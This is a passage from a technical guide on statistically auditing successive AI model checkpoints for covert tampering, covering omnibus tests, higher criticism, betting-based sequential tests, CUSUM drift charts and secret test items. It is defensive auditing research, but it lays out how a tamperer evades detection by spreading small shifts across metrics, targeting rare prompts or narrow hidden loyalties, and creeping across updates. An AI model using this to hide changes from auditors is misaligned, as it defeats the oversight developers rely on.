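Anthropic also asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the assessment, and the review pointed out that the draft left out a borderline result on a metric for sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had omitted the result because it was within the noise. That is a reasonable rule for a public summary, since 60 metrics will usually produce a few borderline results by chance. An auditor looking for tampering should instead retest such a metric on new scenarios, because with 60 metrics and a fixed number of sessions,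 a small real shift will often look borderline too.

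## Small shifts spread across metrics or confined to few prompts

When an auditor tests 100 metrics with a Bonferroni correction, they flag a metric only if its measured difference exceeds 3.48 standard errors. An insider could change many behaviors slightly, so that no single metric is likely to cross that threshold. They could also change the answers to only a few kinds of prompts, so that the averages barely move. An auditor can often detect many small shifts by testing all the metrics together. For a change limited to a few prompts, which prompts the auditor includes matters more than which test they use.

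### One hundred metrics, each shifted by one standard error

Suppose the noise in the 100 metrics is independent, and an insider has raised every metric by one standard error. For the medical assistant's harmful-advice rate, with 1,160 shared questions, one standard error is about 0.7 points. Assume for simplicity that the ordinary update has no average effect. Each metric's z-score is its measured difference divided by its standard error, so the insider's shift moves the center of the z-scores' bell curve from 0 to 1.

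With Bonferroni, a shifted metric crosses the threshold if noise adds at least another 2.48 standard errors, which has a probability of 0.656%. The probability that none of the 100 metrics crosses it is 0.99344¹⁰⁰, or 51.8%, so the auditor detects a shift in 48% of audits.

An omnibus test checks only whether anything changed. The simplest one sums the squared z-scores. If nothing has changed, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 100 and exceeds 124.3 in 5% of audits. If every metric shifts by one standard error, the expected square of each z-score rises by 1², so the mean of the sum rises to 200. The standard deviation becomes √(2 × (100 + 2 × 100)), or 24.5. The threshold of 124.3 is about three standard deviations below the new mean, and the power is above 99.9%.

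If the insider has shifted only ten metrics, both tests have low power. Bonferroni's is 1 − 0.99344¹⁰ × 0.9995⁹⁰, or 10.5%. The sum of squares has a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 15.5, which gives a power of 17.5%. An auditor who had chosen the right ten metrics in advance could add their z-scores and divide by √10. The result has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10/√10, or 3.16, so it exceeds 1.96 in 88.5% of audits.

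The table adds two other patterns. "Equal-weight sum" means the sum of all 100 z-scores divided by 10. The last column assumes the auditor guessed the right metrics and directions.

| What changed | Bonferroni | Sum of squares | Equal-weight sum | Correctly weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 metrics up by 1 standard error | 48% | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 50 metrics up and 50 down by 1 | 48% | >99.9% | 5% | >99.9% |
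| 10 metrics up by 1 | 10.5% | 17.5% | 17% | 88.5% |
| 1 metric up by 4 | 71% | 29% | 7% | 98% |

No test is best for every pattern of shifts. Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the equal-weight sum but not in the sum of squares. Bonferroni is better than the sum of squares when only one of the 100 metrics has moved, and by a lot, because the sum of squares also includes the noise from the other 99.

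*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that the power of the sum-of-squares test depends on the sum of the squared shifts divided by √M, where M is the number of metrics. With 100 metrics, this ratio is 10 if all of them shift by one standard error and 1 if only ten do. Adding metrics that an insider is unlikely to affect therefore lowers the power.

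### Omnibus tests for correlated metrics and sparse shifts

The sum of squares assumes independent noise, but metrics scored on the same answers usually have correlated noise. Hotelling's T² test allows for this. *Lurking Variable Detection via Dimensional Analysis* (2017) gives the version that suits paired data:

T² = n d̄ᵀ S⁻¹ d̄

Here n is the number of items, d̄ is the list of M average differences between B and A, and S is the covariance matrix of the item-by-item differences. Multiplying by S⁻¹ prevents two metrics with the same noise from counting as separate evidence. If nothing has changed, T² × (n − M)/(M(n − 1)) follows an F distribution with M and n − M degrees of freedom. For 100 metrics and 1,160 shared questions, the threshold for T² is about 138. It would be 124 if the auditor knew the covariance exactly, so estimating it raises the threshold only slightly here.

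In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used a joint test to find a change that no single metric established. Facchini asked the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much to invest in a startup, first in September 2025 and again a year later. The prompts differed only in the founder's name and university, and Facchini measured nine effects, such as the extra money for graduates of elite universities. With the founders' names treated as clusters, no effect had changed significantly after a Holm correction (the smallest adjusted p-value was 0.13), but the joint test gave a p-value of 0.005. A repeat five weeks after the second round detected no change.

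The evidence is weaker than that p-value suggests. The covariance came from only 36 names, and putting the same statistic into Hotelling's formula with n = 36 and M = 9 gives a p-value of about 0.03. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after collecting both rounds of data.

Fisher's combination needs only the p-values. It multiplies the sum of their logarithms by −2. If the M metrics are independent, the result follows a chi-square distribution with 2M degrees of freedom. The five p-values used earlier to compare corrections give 34.1, for a combined p-value of about 0.0002. If the metrics' test statistics had a correlation of 0.5, the combined p-value would be roughly 0.004. In the example with 100 metrics, Fisher's combination of two-sided p-values has nearly the same power as the sum of squares.

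Higher criticism tests for an unexpectedly large number of small p-values. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) traces the idea to a story John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring, in standard deviations, how far the number of significant results exceeds the number expected by chance. If 11 of an auditor's 100 metrics were significant at the 5% level, the excess would be (0.11 − 0.05) × √100 / √(0.05 × 0.95), or 2.75 standard deviations.

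Donoho and Jin compute this excess at many significance levels and take the largest. With the p-values sorted from smallest to largest, so that p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest, the statistic is

HC = max over i of √M (i/M − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎))

The maximum is usually taken over the smaller half of the p-values. For small shifts, the most informative z-score threshold is about twice the size of the shift. If some metrics have moved by one standard error, the clearest sign is more z-scores above two than chance would produce, because unchanged metrics rarely have scores that high.

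Because the statistic takes the largest excess, the threshold has to be higher than the value of about 2 that Tukey suggested. A later review, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), recommends finding the threshold by simulation. It also recommends a version of the statistic that ignores p-values below 1/M, because a single tiny p-value can otherwise dominate the result. For 1,000 independent tests, the 5% threshold is 3.17 for this version and 4.77 for the original.

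### The detection boundary

Some shifts are too rare and too small for any test to find. To describe the limit, suppose there are N independent scores, a share N^(−β) of them have shifted, and each of those has moved by √(2r ln N) standard errors. A larger β means fewer shifted scores, and a larger r means larger shifts. The detection boundary, which the statistician Yuri Ingster derived and Donoho and Jin restate, is

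r = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

When r is above the boundary, the best test's chances of a false alarm and of a miss both approach zero as N grows. When r is below it, the two chances add up to nearly one for every test, which is hardly better than flagging checkpoints at random.

Higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary, even though the auditor doesn't know β or r. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg do so only when β is at least 3/4, so they miss some detectable patterns of many small shifts. Arias-Castro and colleagues show that the sum of squares is close to optimal when β is below 1/2, that is, when more than about √N scores have moved.

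The table applies the formula to an auditor who splits 100 metrics into 100 topics each, which gives 10,000 scores.

| Shifted scores among 10,000 | β | Boundary (standard errors) | Shift that Bonferroni needs (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.60 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 2.81 | 2.81 |

These are limits for very large N, and audits approach them slowly as N grows. Ten shifted metrics out of 100, each moved by one standard error, give a β of 0.5 and an r of 0.11, which is above the boundary, but the sum of squares had a power of only 17.5%. For almost the same β and r, Donoho and Jin calculate that even with a million tests, the excess at the most informative level averages 2.76, not far above their approximate threshold of 2.29. The boundary is therefore more useful for choosing a test than for planning the size of an audit.

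A direct calculation gives a limit for 100 metrics. Suppose each metric has a one-in-ten chance of a one-standard-error shift, equally likely to be up or down. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the power of any test with a 5% false-positive rate is at most

0.05 + √(0.05 × 0.95 × V)

where V is the variance of the likelihood ratio when nothing has changed. Here V = (1 + 0.1² × (cosh 1 − 1))¹⁰⁰ − 1, or 0.72, so the power is at most 23.5%. The sum of squares already gets most of the way there. To do much better, the auditor needs less noise or a good guess about which metrics moved.

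### How correlation weakens pooling

Pooling 100 metrics works well because independent errors mostly cancel. If every pair of z-scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum is 100 + 9,900ρ. When every metric has moved up by one standard error, the sum averages 100, and dividing it by its standard deviation gives

z = 100 / √(100 + 9,900ρ)

With independent noise, z is 10. At a correlation of 0.1, z is 100/√1,090, or 3.0, and the power falls to 86%. At 0.5, z is 1.4 and the power is 29%. Adding more metrics hardly helps, because z can't exceed 1/√ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, that limit is 3.2.

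Setting the threshold as if the metrics were independent causes many false alarms when they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.1, an equal-weight sum would flag 55% of unchanged checkpoints, and the sum of squares would flag about 10%.

Hotelling's test corrects the false-alarm rate, but it can lose most of its power when all the metrics move in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.1, its power against 100 equal shifts is 16%, even if the auditor knows the covariance exactly. The test discounts the kind of movement that shared noise often produces, and here the implanted shift resembles it. *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data* (2010) gives an example with two metrics whose correlation works out to 0.9. A one-unit shift in one metric alone is as easy to detect as a shift of 2.24 units in both metrics in the same direction, or 0.51 units in opposite directions. An auditor worried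 about a general rise in harmful behavior should therefore use an equal-weight sum with the correct variance as well as an omnibus test.

*Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) cites earlier work showing that even weak dependence between scores can greatly change the distribution of the higher criticism statistic when nothing has shifted. Bonferroni doesn't have this problem. If all the metrics share questions, the random swaps in Westfall and Young's method give a valid threshold for any of these tests.

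Correlation between metrics can help if only a few of them have moved. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) points out that when all the metrics share exactly the same noise, that noise is a constant and easy to remove. Subtracting the average z-score from each metric's z-score approximately removes it, but would also remove an implanted shift common to all the metrics.

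The grader is one source of shared noise. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of successive grader models on essay scoring and found a significant change in severity in every pair. If the developer of a hosted grader updates it between the tests of A and B, many metrics could move together, which is another reason to have one grader score both sets of answers.

### Covariance estimates from a few clean reruns

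The auditor can use the evaluation items to estimate how evaluation noise is correlated across metrics. Doing the same for run noise requires clean reruns, and 100 metrics have 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) states that Hotelling's test for two groups needs a total sample larger than the number of metrics plus one, so comparing B with clean reruns on 100 metrics would take at least 101 reruns.

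*On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) describes Bai and Saranadasa's finding that, even when this requirement is met, the test performs poorly if the number of metrics is close to the sample size. They proposed a statistic that adds up the squared differences without inverting the covariance matrix. In *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T² test in high dimension*, Li, Aue and colleagues (2016) keep the inverse but stabilize it by first adding a constant to the matrix's diagonal. *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011) reduces the metrics to a smaller number of random combinations. All three methods are useful with dozens of runs, but none can recover the correlations among 100 metrics from five runs.

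With five reruns, it is better to combine the metrics into one or two composite scores before seeing the results. The auditor can compute a composite for each rerun and measure its variance without knowing how the metrics correlate. The distance needed for significance is 3.0 estimated standard deviations for one composite, 5.5 for two tested jointly with Hotelling's method, and 66 for four.

A composite can also reduce the smallest shift that is detectable despite run noise. If every metric has the same run noise τ and the pairwise correlation is 0.1, the average of 100 metrics has a run noise of 0.33τ. With τ known and unlimited items, the auditor could detect a shift of 0.9τ shared by all the metrics, compared with 4.3τ when testing them one by one. This advantage disappears if the insider moved only a few metrics.

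A few repeats per condition don't provide enough data to test each metric separately either. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) compared 13 models in two conditions on six metrics, with three repeats. It used a sign-flip test for each model and metric, but three repeats allow only eight sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.25 and none of the 78 comparisons was significant. A joint test used all 39 combinations of model and repeat, flipping the six metrics together to preserve their correlations. Its outcome depended on which results it treated as interchangeable, so the larger sample required a stronger assumption.

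### A shift on a small share of prompts

So far each metric has been an average over all its items. Suppose an insider changes the answers to only a share π of the items and raises the rate of harmful advice on those by Δ. The overall rate then rises by πΔ. The number of items needed to detect the shift is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so it grows roughly as 1/π².

Suppose the medical assistant's harmful-advice rate rises from 10% to 30% on one topic and stays at 10% elsewhere. The table uses the noise from the pilot run, with one answer per question from each checkpoint. In the last column, the auditor divides the questions equally among topics, tests each topic separately, and applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of topics.

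| Share of questions affected | Rise in the overall rate (points) | Questions needed to test the overall rate | Questions needed to test every topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (one topic in 10) | 2 | 2,550 | 690 |
| 5% (one topic in 20) | 1 | 10,200 | 1,540 |
| 1% (one topic in 100) | 0.2 | 255,000 | 9,600 |

Testing by topic works because the shift is still 20 points within the affected topic. Each topic needs only 70 to 100 questions, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of topics. These figures are approximate because the samples are so small, and an exact test would need somewhat more questions. The auditor also has to score the clean reruns by topic, because run noise is probably larger within a topic than in the overall rate.

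This kind of stratified testing helps only if the topics match the way the insider chose the prompts. If the harmful answers depend on the user's profession instead, every medical topic will contain a few affected questions and no topic will stand out. The auditor can vary several features at once, such as topic, language, the user's stated profession and the length of the conversation, and test each feature separately. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because four features with ten values each make 10,000 combinations.

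Topic scores also change in ordinary updates. Cacioli found that the subjects that improved and declined differed between two model families, and that asking each question only once missed 42% of the items whose scores had reliably changed. Collecting several answers per item therefore helps an auditor identify which items changed. But 21% to 28% of all items changed reliably in those updates, so a test that looks for a change in any item would flag almost every update.

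A test may not include the rare conditions that trigger a behavior. If a behavior appears on one prompt in 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 prompts has an 82% chance of missing all such prompts. When no item elicits the behavior, any difference between the two checkpoints' scores has another cause, so the test flags the implanted shift no more often than it raises false alarms. Collecting more answers to the same items doesn't help. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that auditors who could only prompt the models rarely distinguished those with a narrow hidden loyalty from ordinary ones, although knowing whom the model favored helped somewhat.

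### Secret items and tests for likely agendas

An insider who knows every item and threshold can check a change against them before the auditor does. The auditor can prevent this by storing some metrics and items, along with the grader's instructions, where the training team can't read them. Test prompts also shouldn't appear in logs that the team can search.

Secret items are useful even for a behavior that the public tests already cover. Suppose the auditor has 1,160 public and 1,160 secret questions about harmful advice, drawn in the same way. If B's rate of harmful advice has risen on the secret questions but not on the public ones, someone may have trained it to behave well on the public set. The standard error of the gap between the two rises is about 1.0 point, so its MDE is 2.8 points. Much of the run noise cancels because both sets measure the same behavior in the same model. Such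 a gap can also arise by accident, for example if the public questions leaked into the training data.

Rotating the metrics makes it harder for an insider to predict which ones the auditor will use. If an insider changed five of 200 metrics and the auditor randomly chose 40 to test, the audit would have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five. Testing fewer metrics leaves more items for each and reduces the penalty for multiple tests. However, a single audit can miss every changed metric, so the auditor should test the most dangerous behaviors every time and rotate the rest.

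Auditors can also use what they know about likely motives. A change meant to favor one company would probably affect product recommendations, criticism of the company and descriptions of its competitors. To test for that agenda, the auditor can predict in advance how each metric would move, form a contrast by adding the z-scores with matching signs and weights, and divide it by its standard deviation. If the metrics are independent, the best weights are proportional to the expected shifts in the z-scores.

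The guess doesn't have to be perfect. In the example where ten of 100 metrics rise by one standard error, a contrast on exactly those ten has 88.5% power. Adding ten unchanged metrics lowers the power to 61%. If the contrast covers ten metrics but only five of them rose, the power is 35%, still twice that of the sum of squares. Testing five agendas with a Bonferroni correction gives 72% power if one of them is exactly right.

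A contrast for the wrong agenda is useless, so the auditor should combine contrasts with an omnibus test, the sum of squares. It is reasonable to split the 5% false-positive rate equally between the two. Even at 2.5%, the sum of squares would almost certainly detect the change if the insider moved all 100 metrics by one standard error.

### Whether staying small makes a change harmless

An insider who wants to avoid detection has to give up some of the intended effect, and a better audit forces them to give up more. If evaluation noise dominates, using four times as many items halves the standard error, so a shift of one standard error becomes a shift of two. If ten of 100 metrics have shifted, this raises the power of the Bonferroni test from 10.5% to 53% and that of the sum-of-squares test from 17.5% to 79%.

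A change small enough to pass a good audit plausibly does little harm when the harm depends on the average behavior in a modest number of conversations. For example, an employee who wants a company's internal assistant to recommend a particular supplier gains little if it does so in one additional conversation in 200.

The argument fails for a widely used model. If the medical assistant answered a million questions a day, a rise of 0.7 percentage points in its harmful-advice rate would mean 7,000 more harmful answers daily. Averaging 100 metrics could reveal the change if the insider had moved them all, but a shift of one standard error in a single metric would usually go unnoticed. Small shifts can also accumulate over successive releases.

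It also fails when a few answers do most of the harm. Bad advice to one senior official could matter more than thousands of slightly biased answers to the public, yet it would barely affect an average over ordinary prompts. The insider can leave other behavior unchanged and give up very little. For high-stakes uses, the auditor should write separate items that imitate those users and their decisions, and base the acceptable shift on the harm it could do rather than the noise in the test.

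## Sequential tests and drift over several checkpoints

The sample sizes so far assume that the auditor fixes the number of questions in advance and tests once. Many auditors would rather ask questions in batches and stop as soon as the result is clear, and most have to repeat the audit for every new checkpoint. Both practices involve repeated testing, which increases the chance of a false alarm.

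Suppose A and B have the same true rate of harmful advice, and the auditor asks 1,160 shared questions in 20 batches of 58. After each batch, the auditor computes a p-value from all the answers so far and stops if it is below 5%. The probability of a false alarm is then about 25%, which is lower than the 64% for twenty independent tests because these checks share most of their data. Even with five checks, the probability is 14%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that an auditor who keeps checking forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

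*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested the common monitoring practice of repeating a significance test on a moving window of recent scores after every new observation. On two data sets, this practice raised false alarms in 75% and 67% of streams where nothing had changed.

### Testing by betting

Testing by betting replaces the p-value with the winnings from a series of bets that are fair if nothing has changed. The auditor starts with a wealth of 1 and must place each bet before seeing its result.

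For pass/fail scores, the auditor can bet on each question where the checkpoints disagree. If the two rates are equal, the harmful answer is equally likely to be A's or B's. The auditor stakes a share λ of the current wealth on its being B's:

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + λ) if B gave the harmful answer

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 − λ) if A gave it

The two multipliers average 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1 if nothing has changed. The sequence W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on is called the wealth process. Ville's inequality limits how often it can grow large by luck:

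P(W_t ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the auditor stops when wealth reaches 20, which is 1/α for an α of 5%. No stopping rule can make a fair game profitable, so the expected wealth at the end is still at most 1. If more than 5% of unchanged models reached 20, those cases alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. The auditor can therefore check after every question, stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, and keep asking if it hasn't.

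Here is a short run with λ = 1/3:

| Disagreement | Harmful answer from | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 4/3 | 1.33 |
| 2 | B | 4/3 | 1.78 |
| 3 | A | 2/3 | 1.19 |
| 4 | B | 4/3 | 1.58 |
| 5 | B | 4/3 | 2.11 |
| 6 | A | 2/3 | 1.40 |
| 7 | B | 4/3 | 1.87 |
| 8 | B | 4/3 | 2.50 |

In the earlier McNemar example, B gave the harmful answer in 46 of 69 disagreements, which would bring the wealth to 50. If the disagreements arrived at a steady rate and B's share of harmful answers stayed constant, the wealth would pass 20 at about the 53rd disagreement, after roughly 890 questions.

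The false-alarm guarantee holds for any stake, but power depends heavily on the stake chosen. A stake of 1/3 is best when B gives two thirds of the harmful answers. On the same 69 disagreements, a stake of 5% would end with a wealth of only 2.9, and a stake of 90% would lose almost everything.

### The cost of being able to stop at any time

With the best stake, the auditor would need up to roughly 1,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%, compared with 910 for a fixed one-sided test. But the betting test would stop within about 700 questions in half of all audits.

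An auditor rarely knows the best stake, so Kotawala spreads the starting wealth over 98 possible splits of the disagreements, in both directions. With this method, the 46-to-23 split gives a wealth of about 7, which isn't enough, so the auditor would have to ask more questions. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.8% for the same split.

Kotawala estimates that keeping a test valid no matter when the results are checked multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.15 on a 12,032-question exam. For the medical assistant, that would mean about 2,500 questions instead of 1,160. In simulations of two other comparisons, the test stopped on average at 1.84 and 2.32 times the fixed sample size.

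For one pair of models on the exam, Kotawala concludes that the data fail the continuous test, even though the fixed test's p-value is about 0.006%. This appears to be a mistake, because the disagreements split 1,680 to 1,454, which gives a wealth of nearly 80 by Kotawala's formula. The exam is slightly too small to give 80% power against a difference of that size, but this result is significant.

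If the auditor can schedule the checks in advance, a group-sequential test needs far fewer questions than betting. With five equally spaced checks and a threshold of 2.41 standard errors at each, the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%, and the maximum number of questions rises by only about 23%, to 1,430. Betting is the better choice when nobody knows how long the monitoring will last.

### An auditing test that learns how to bet

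The test by Richter and colleagues works for any behavior score between 0 and 1. Both models answer each prompt, and a scoring function gives A's answer a score b and B's answer a score b′. The test then multiplies the wealth by

S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

The betting function φ is a small neural network whose output lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so wealth can't become negative. After each batch, the test retrains φ on all the scores so far to make wealth grow as fast as possible, and uses the new version only on later batches. Each bet is therefore fixed before its data arrive, as Ville's inequality requires. The network can also learn to detect differences that leave the average unchanged, such as a few extremely toxic answers offset by many slightly milder ones.

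ε is the tolerance. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted φ could achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so false alarms stay below 5%.

They first tested for any change at all (ε = 0), using toxicity scores from Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. They ran the test 48 times per checkpoint, with up to 2,000 prompts each time. The test detected a change in almost 80% of runs even for the checkpoints closest to the original, and needed fewer prompts for the more distant ones.

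False positives stayed below 5% when the original models were compared with themselves. Each of the ten altered Llama checkpoints was also compared with itself in 24 runs. One checkpoint produced two false positives (8%) and the other nine produced none, so there were only two in 240 runs.

Their comparison with a repeated classical test is less conclusive. They applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, after every batch of 25 prompts. It gave four false alarms in 72 runs, while the betting test gave one. Checking up to 160 times per run should have produced far more. The shared prompts probably kept the number low, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is designed for independent samples and rejects too rarely when the two sets of scores are positively correlated.

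#### The tolerance experiments

To test the tolerance, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation and writing code. Average toxicity rose in all five models. The model trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences changed the most, even more than a sixth model that had been deliberately trained to refuse less.

They varied the tolerance ε from 0.0038, the estimated distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, to 0.076. With small tolerances, the test flagged all five models in every one of 24 runs. Detection fell as ε approached a model's estimated distance, and nearly all results were negative once ε exceeded it. For one model, the test still raised three alarms in 24 runs at each of two tolerances above its estimated distance. If the true alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms in 24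 runs would occur about 12% of the time. The distance estimates are uncertain, since some were still rising when the data ran out.

In the translation experiment, the acceptable change was the effect of adding examples to Llama 3's prompt. This raised its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 0.168 to 0.177. A multilingual model, Aya 23 8B, scored 0.297, and the test distinguished it from Llama 3 in nearly all 32 runs after 100 prompts.

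With larger models, the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. The tolerance was based on the effect of adding examples, which had raised Llama 3 70B's score from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya 23 35B scored 0.123, so the tolerance was about as large as the difference between the two models. The negative result was reasonable, but it meant accepting a score more than 50% higher than Llama's original one.

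A tolerance can also hide shifts larger than itself. For the medical assistant, a rise of two points is a distance of nearly 0.02. But most questions produce no disagreement, so even the best bets make wealth grow by only about 0.34% per question. A tolerance of 0.01 shrinks wealth by 1% per question, so the test would probably never flag the rise. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any distance above the tolerance, but their proof applies only when wealth grows on average, which it doesn't here. In their experiments they estimated distances from the growth of wealth, and an auditor should choose the tolerance on that scale too. Even their strictest tolerance, 0.0038, would hide this rise.

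#### What the test leaves out

The test accounts for evaluation noise but not run noise, so with enough prompts and a tolerance ε of zero, it would flag even a clean rerun. A larger ε can absorb some of the run noise, but the auditor has to measure that noise first. Richter and colleagues also say the test isn't designed for isolated changes such as backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

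The test can cover several behaviors if the same prompts elicit all of them, because φ can take a list of scores instead of one. It can't give each behavior its own tolerance, so Richter and colleagues suggest parallel tests with a Bonferroni correction for that purpose. With 100 tests, each test's wealth would have to reach 2,000 instead of 20, which takes about 2.5 times as many questions at the same growth rate.

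### Small shifts along a chain of checkpoints

Developers update a model many times, and the easiest comparison is with the version just before. *RADE* (2026), for example, proposes measuring the share of requests for which two consecutive versions choose different kinds of response, such as one answering and the other declining. It recommends using this measure to find requests that need inspection. The measure doesn't record the direction of the changes, so a series of ten small moves toward unsafe answers could look like harmless fluctuation.

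Medical researchers call the same problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, quality can decline steadily. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated this for diagnostic software. Each proposed update lowered one accuracy measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. The approval rule allowed a loss of up to five points relative to the current version, and updates kept passing until both measures were significantly worse than at the start.

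Now suppose each of ten updates raises the medical assistant's harmful-advice rate by 0.5 points, from 10% to 15% in total. The auditor compares each checkpoint with its predecessor on 1,160 fresh questions, with a standard error of 0.7 points. To keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, each test needs a threshold of 2.81 standard errors. Each step then has a 1.8% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is only 17%.

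A fixed anchor is the better reference. This is a trusted checkpoint that the auditor keeps and retests at each update. By the tenth update, the model is about seven standard errors from the anchor. Summing the ten measured steps would be much less precise because their errors accumulate, giving a standard error of 2.2 points.

### A cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart combines evidence from successive comparisons with the anchor. This follows the general approach in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026), which recommends estimating a score's reference behavior and then looking for persistent departures from it. If z_t is checkpoint t's difference from the anchor in standard errors, the chart tracks

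C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

and raises an alarm when C_t exceeds h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back toward zero when nothing has changed. With the common choices k = 0.5 and h = 4, a chart that looks only for increases gives a false alarm about once in 340 checkpoints, if the only noise is evaluation noise.

The table follows the ten updates. The last column shows what the chart would record if every measurement were exact.

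| Update | Rise since the anchor (points) | Chance that the predecessor test flags it | Chance that the anchor test flags it | CUSUM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2% | 2% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2% | 8% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2% | 25% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2% | 52% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2% | 78% | 8.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 2% | >99.9% | 34.3 |

With noise, the chart has about an 80% chance of raising an alarm by the fourth update, compared with 68% for the repeated anchor tests. Its advantage is larger when a small shift stays constant. If one update raises the rate by one point and later updates leave it there, the chart takes about five checkpoints on average to detect the shift, while the anchor tests take about twelve.

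Charts of this kind don't always outperform betting tests. Li compared a betting test with the Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on a real change of grader model that raised most scores slightly. Page–Hinkley detected the change in 8% of runs on one data set and 40% on the other, while the betting test detected it in 97% and 83%.

Li's setup also addresses the risk that the grader changes during long monitoring. The current grader regularly rescores a fixed set of answers that people have already labeled. The model under test can't affect those answers, so a change in the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels is evidence that the grader has changed.

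### How ordinary updates move the model away from the anchor

Ordinary updates also change behavior, so a growing distance from the anchor doesn't prove tampering. The five harmlessly fine-tuned Llama models all became more toxic. If ordinary updates each raised the harmful-advice rate by 0.5 points, the chart would look the same as in the table. An implanted increase of 0.5 points per update would also be hidden if legitimate safety training lowered the rate by the same amount, because the chart would stay flat.

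The auditor should therefore subtract each update's expected effect, estimated from clean reruns, before adding the result to the chart. Errors in these estimates accumulate too. If the auditor underestimates the expected effect by 0.1 points per update, the chart will show a false rise of one point after ten updates.

Run noise also builds up. If each update adds independent run noise with standard deviation τ, and later training doesn't erase it, the accumulated noise has standard deviation τ√t after t updates. An implanted shift of 0.5 points per update grows in proportion to t, so it eventually exceeds the noise. Even with unlimited questions, reaching 80% power would take about eight updates if τ is 0.5 points, and 32 if τ is one point. The chart's threshold has to allow for this growing noise, or false alarms will become common.

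Comparing against an old anchor can also become too lenient a test. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, models first improved and then alternated between getting worse and better. A rule that compared each update only with the original version performed about as badly as approving everything, because even a much worse update could beat the original. Similarly, if safety training had cut the medical assistant's harmful-advice rate from 10% to 6%, someone could raise it back to 10% and it would match the anchor's rate.

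Their remedy is to compare each new version with every version approved so far. Approval requires evidence that the new version is acceptable against each of them, so adding comparisons never makes it easier for a bad update to pass. An auditor who instead looks for significant differences has to correct for the additional tests. Testing against the original anchor, the predecessor and the safest version so far would catch most of the same problems with only three comparisons.

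## Trials on deliberately altered models

A minimum detectable effect (MDE) can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The standard error may leave out a source of noise, the grader may miss the harm in question, or the test items may not elicit it. An auditor can look for these faults by running the whole test to compare a model with itself, where the true shift is zero, and then with copies deliberately altered by increasing amounts.

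The check that takes the least compute is simulation, which needs no model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes simulating each main test twice before any measurement, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. This catches errors in the formula or the code. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) advises calculating the minimum detectable effect from measured variance before a large run, and skipping the run if no feasible sample could detect the effect.

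### Comparing a model with itself

Kaplan's single-author preprint from October 2026 gives the fullest account of such a trial for behavioral metrics. It tested two open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which always answers directly. Every version of each model answered every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases on self-interest, 1 of 40 on acceptance of human oversight, and none of 40 on harmful requests.

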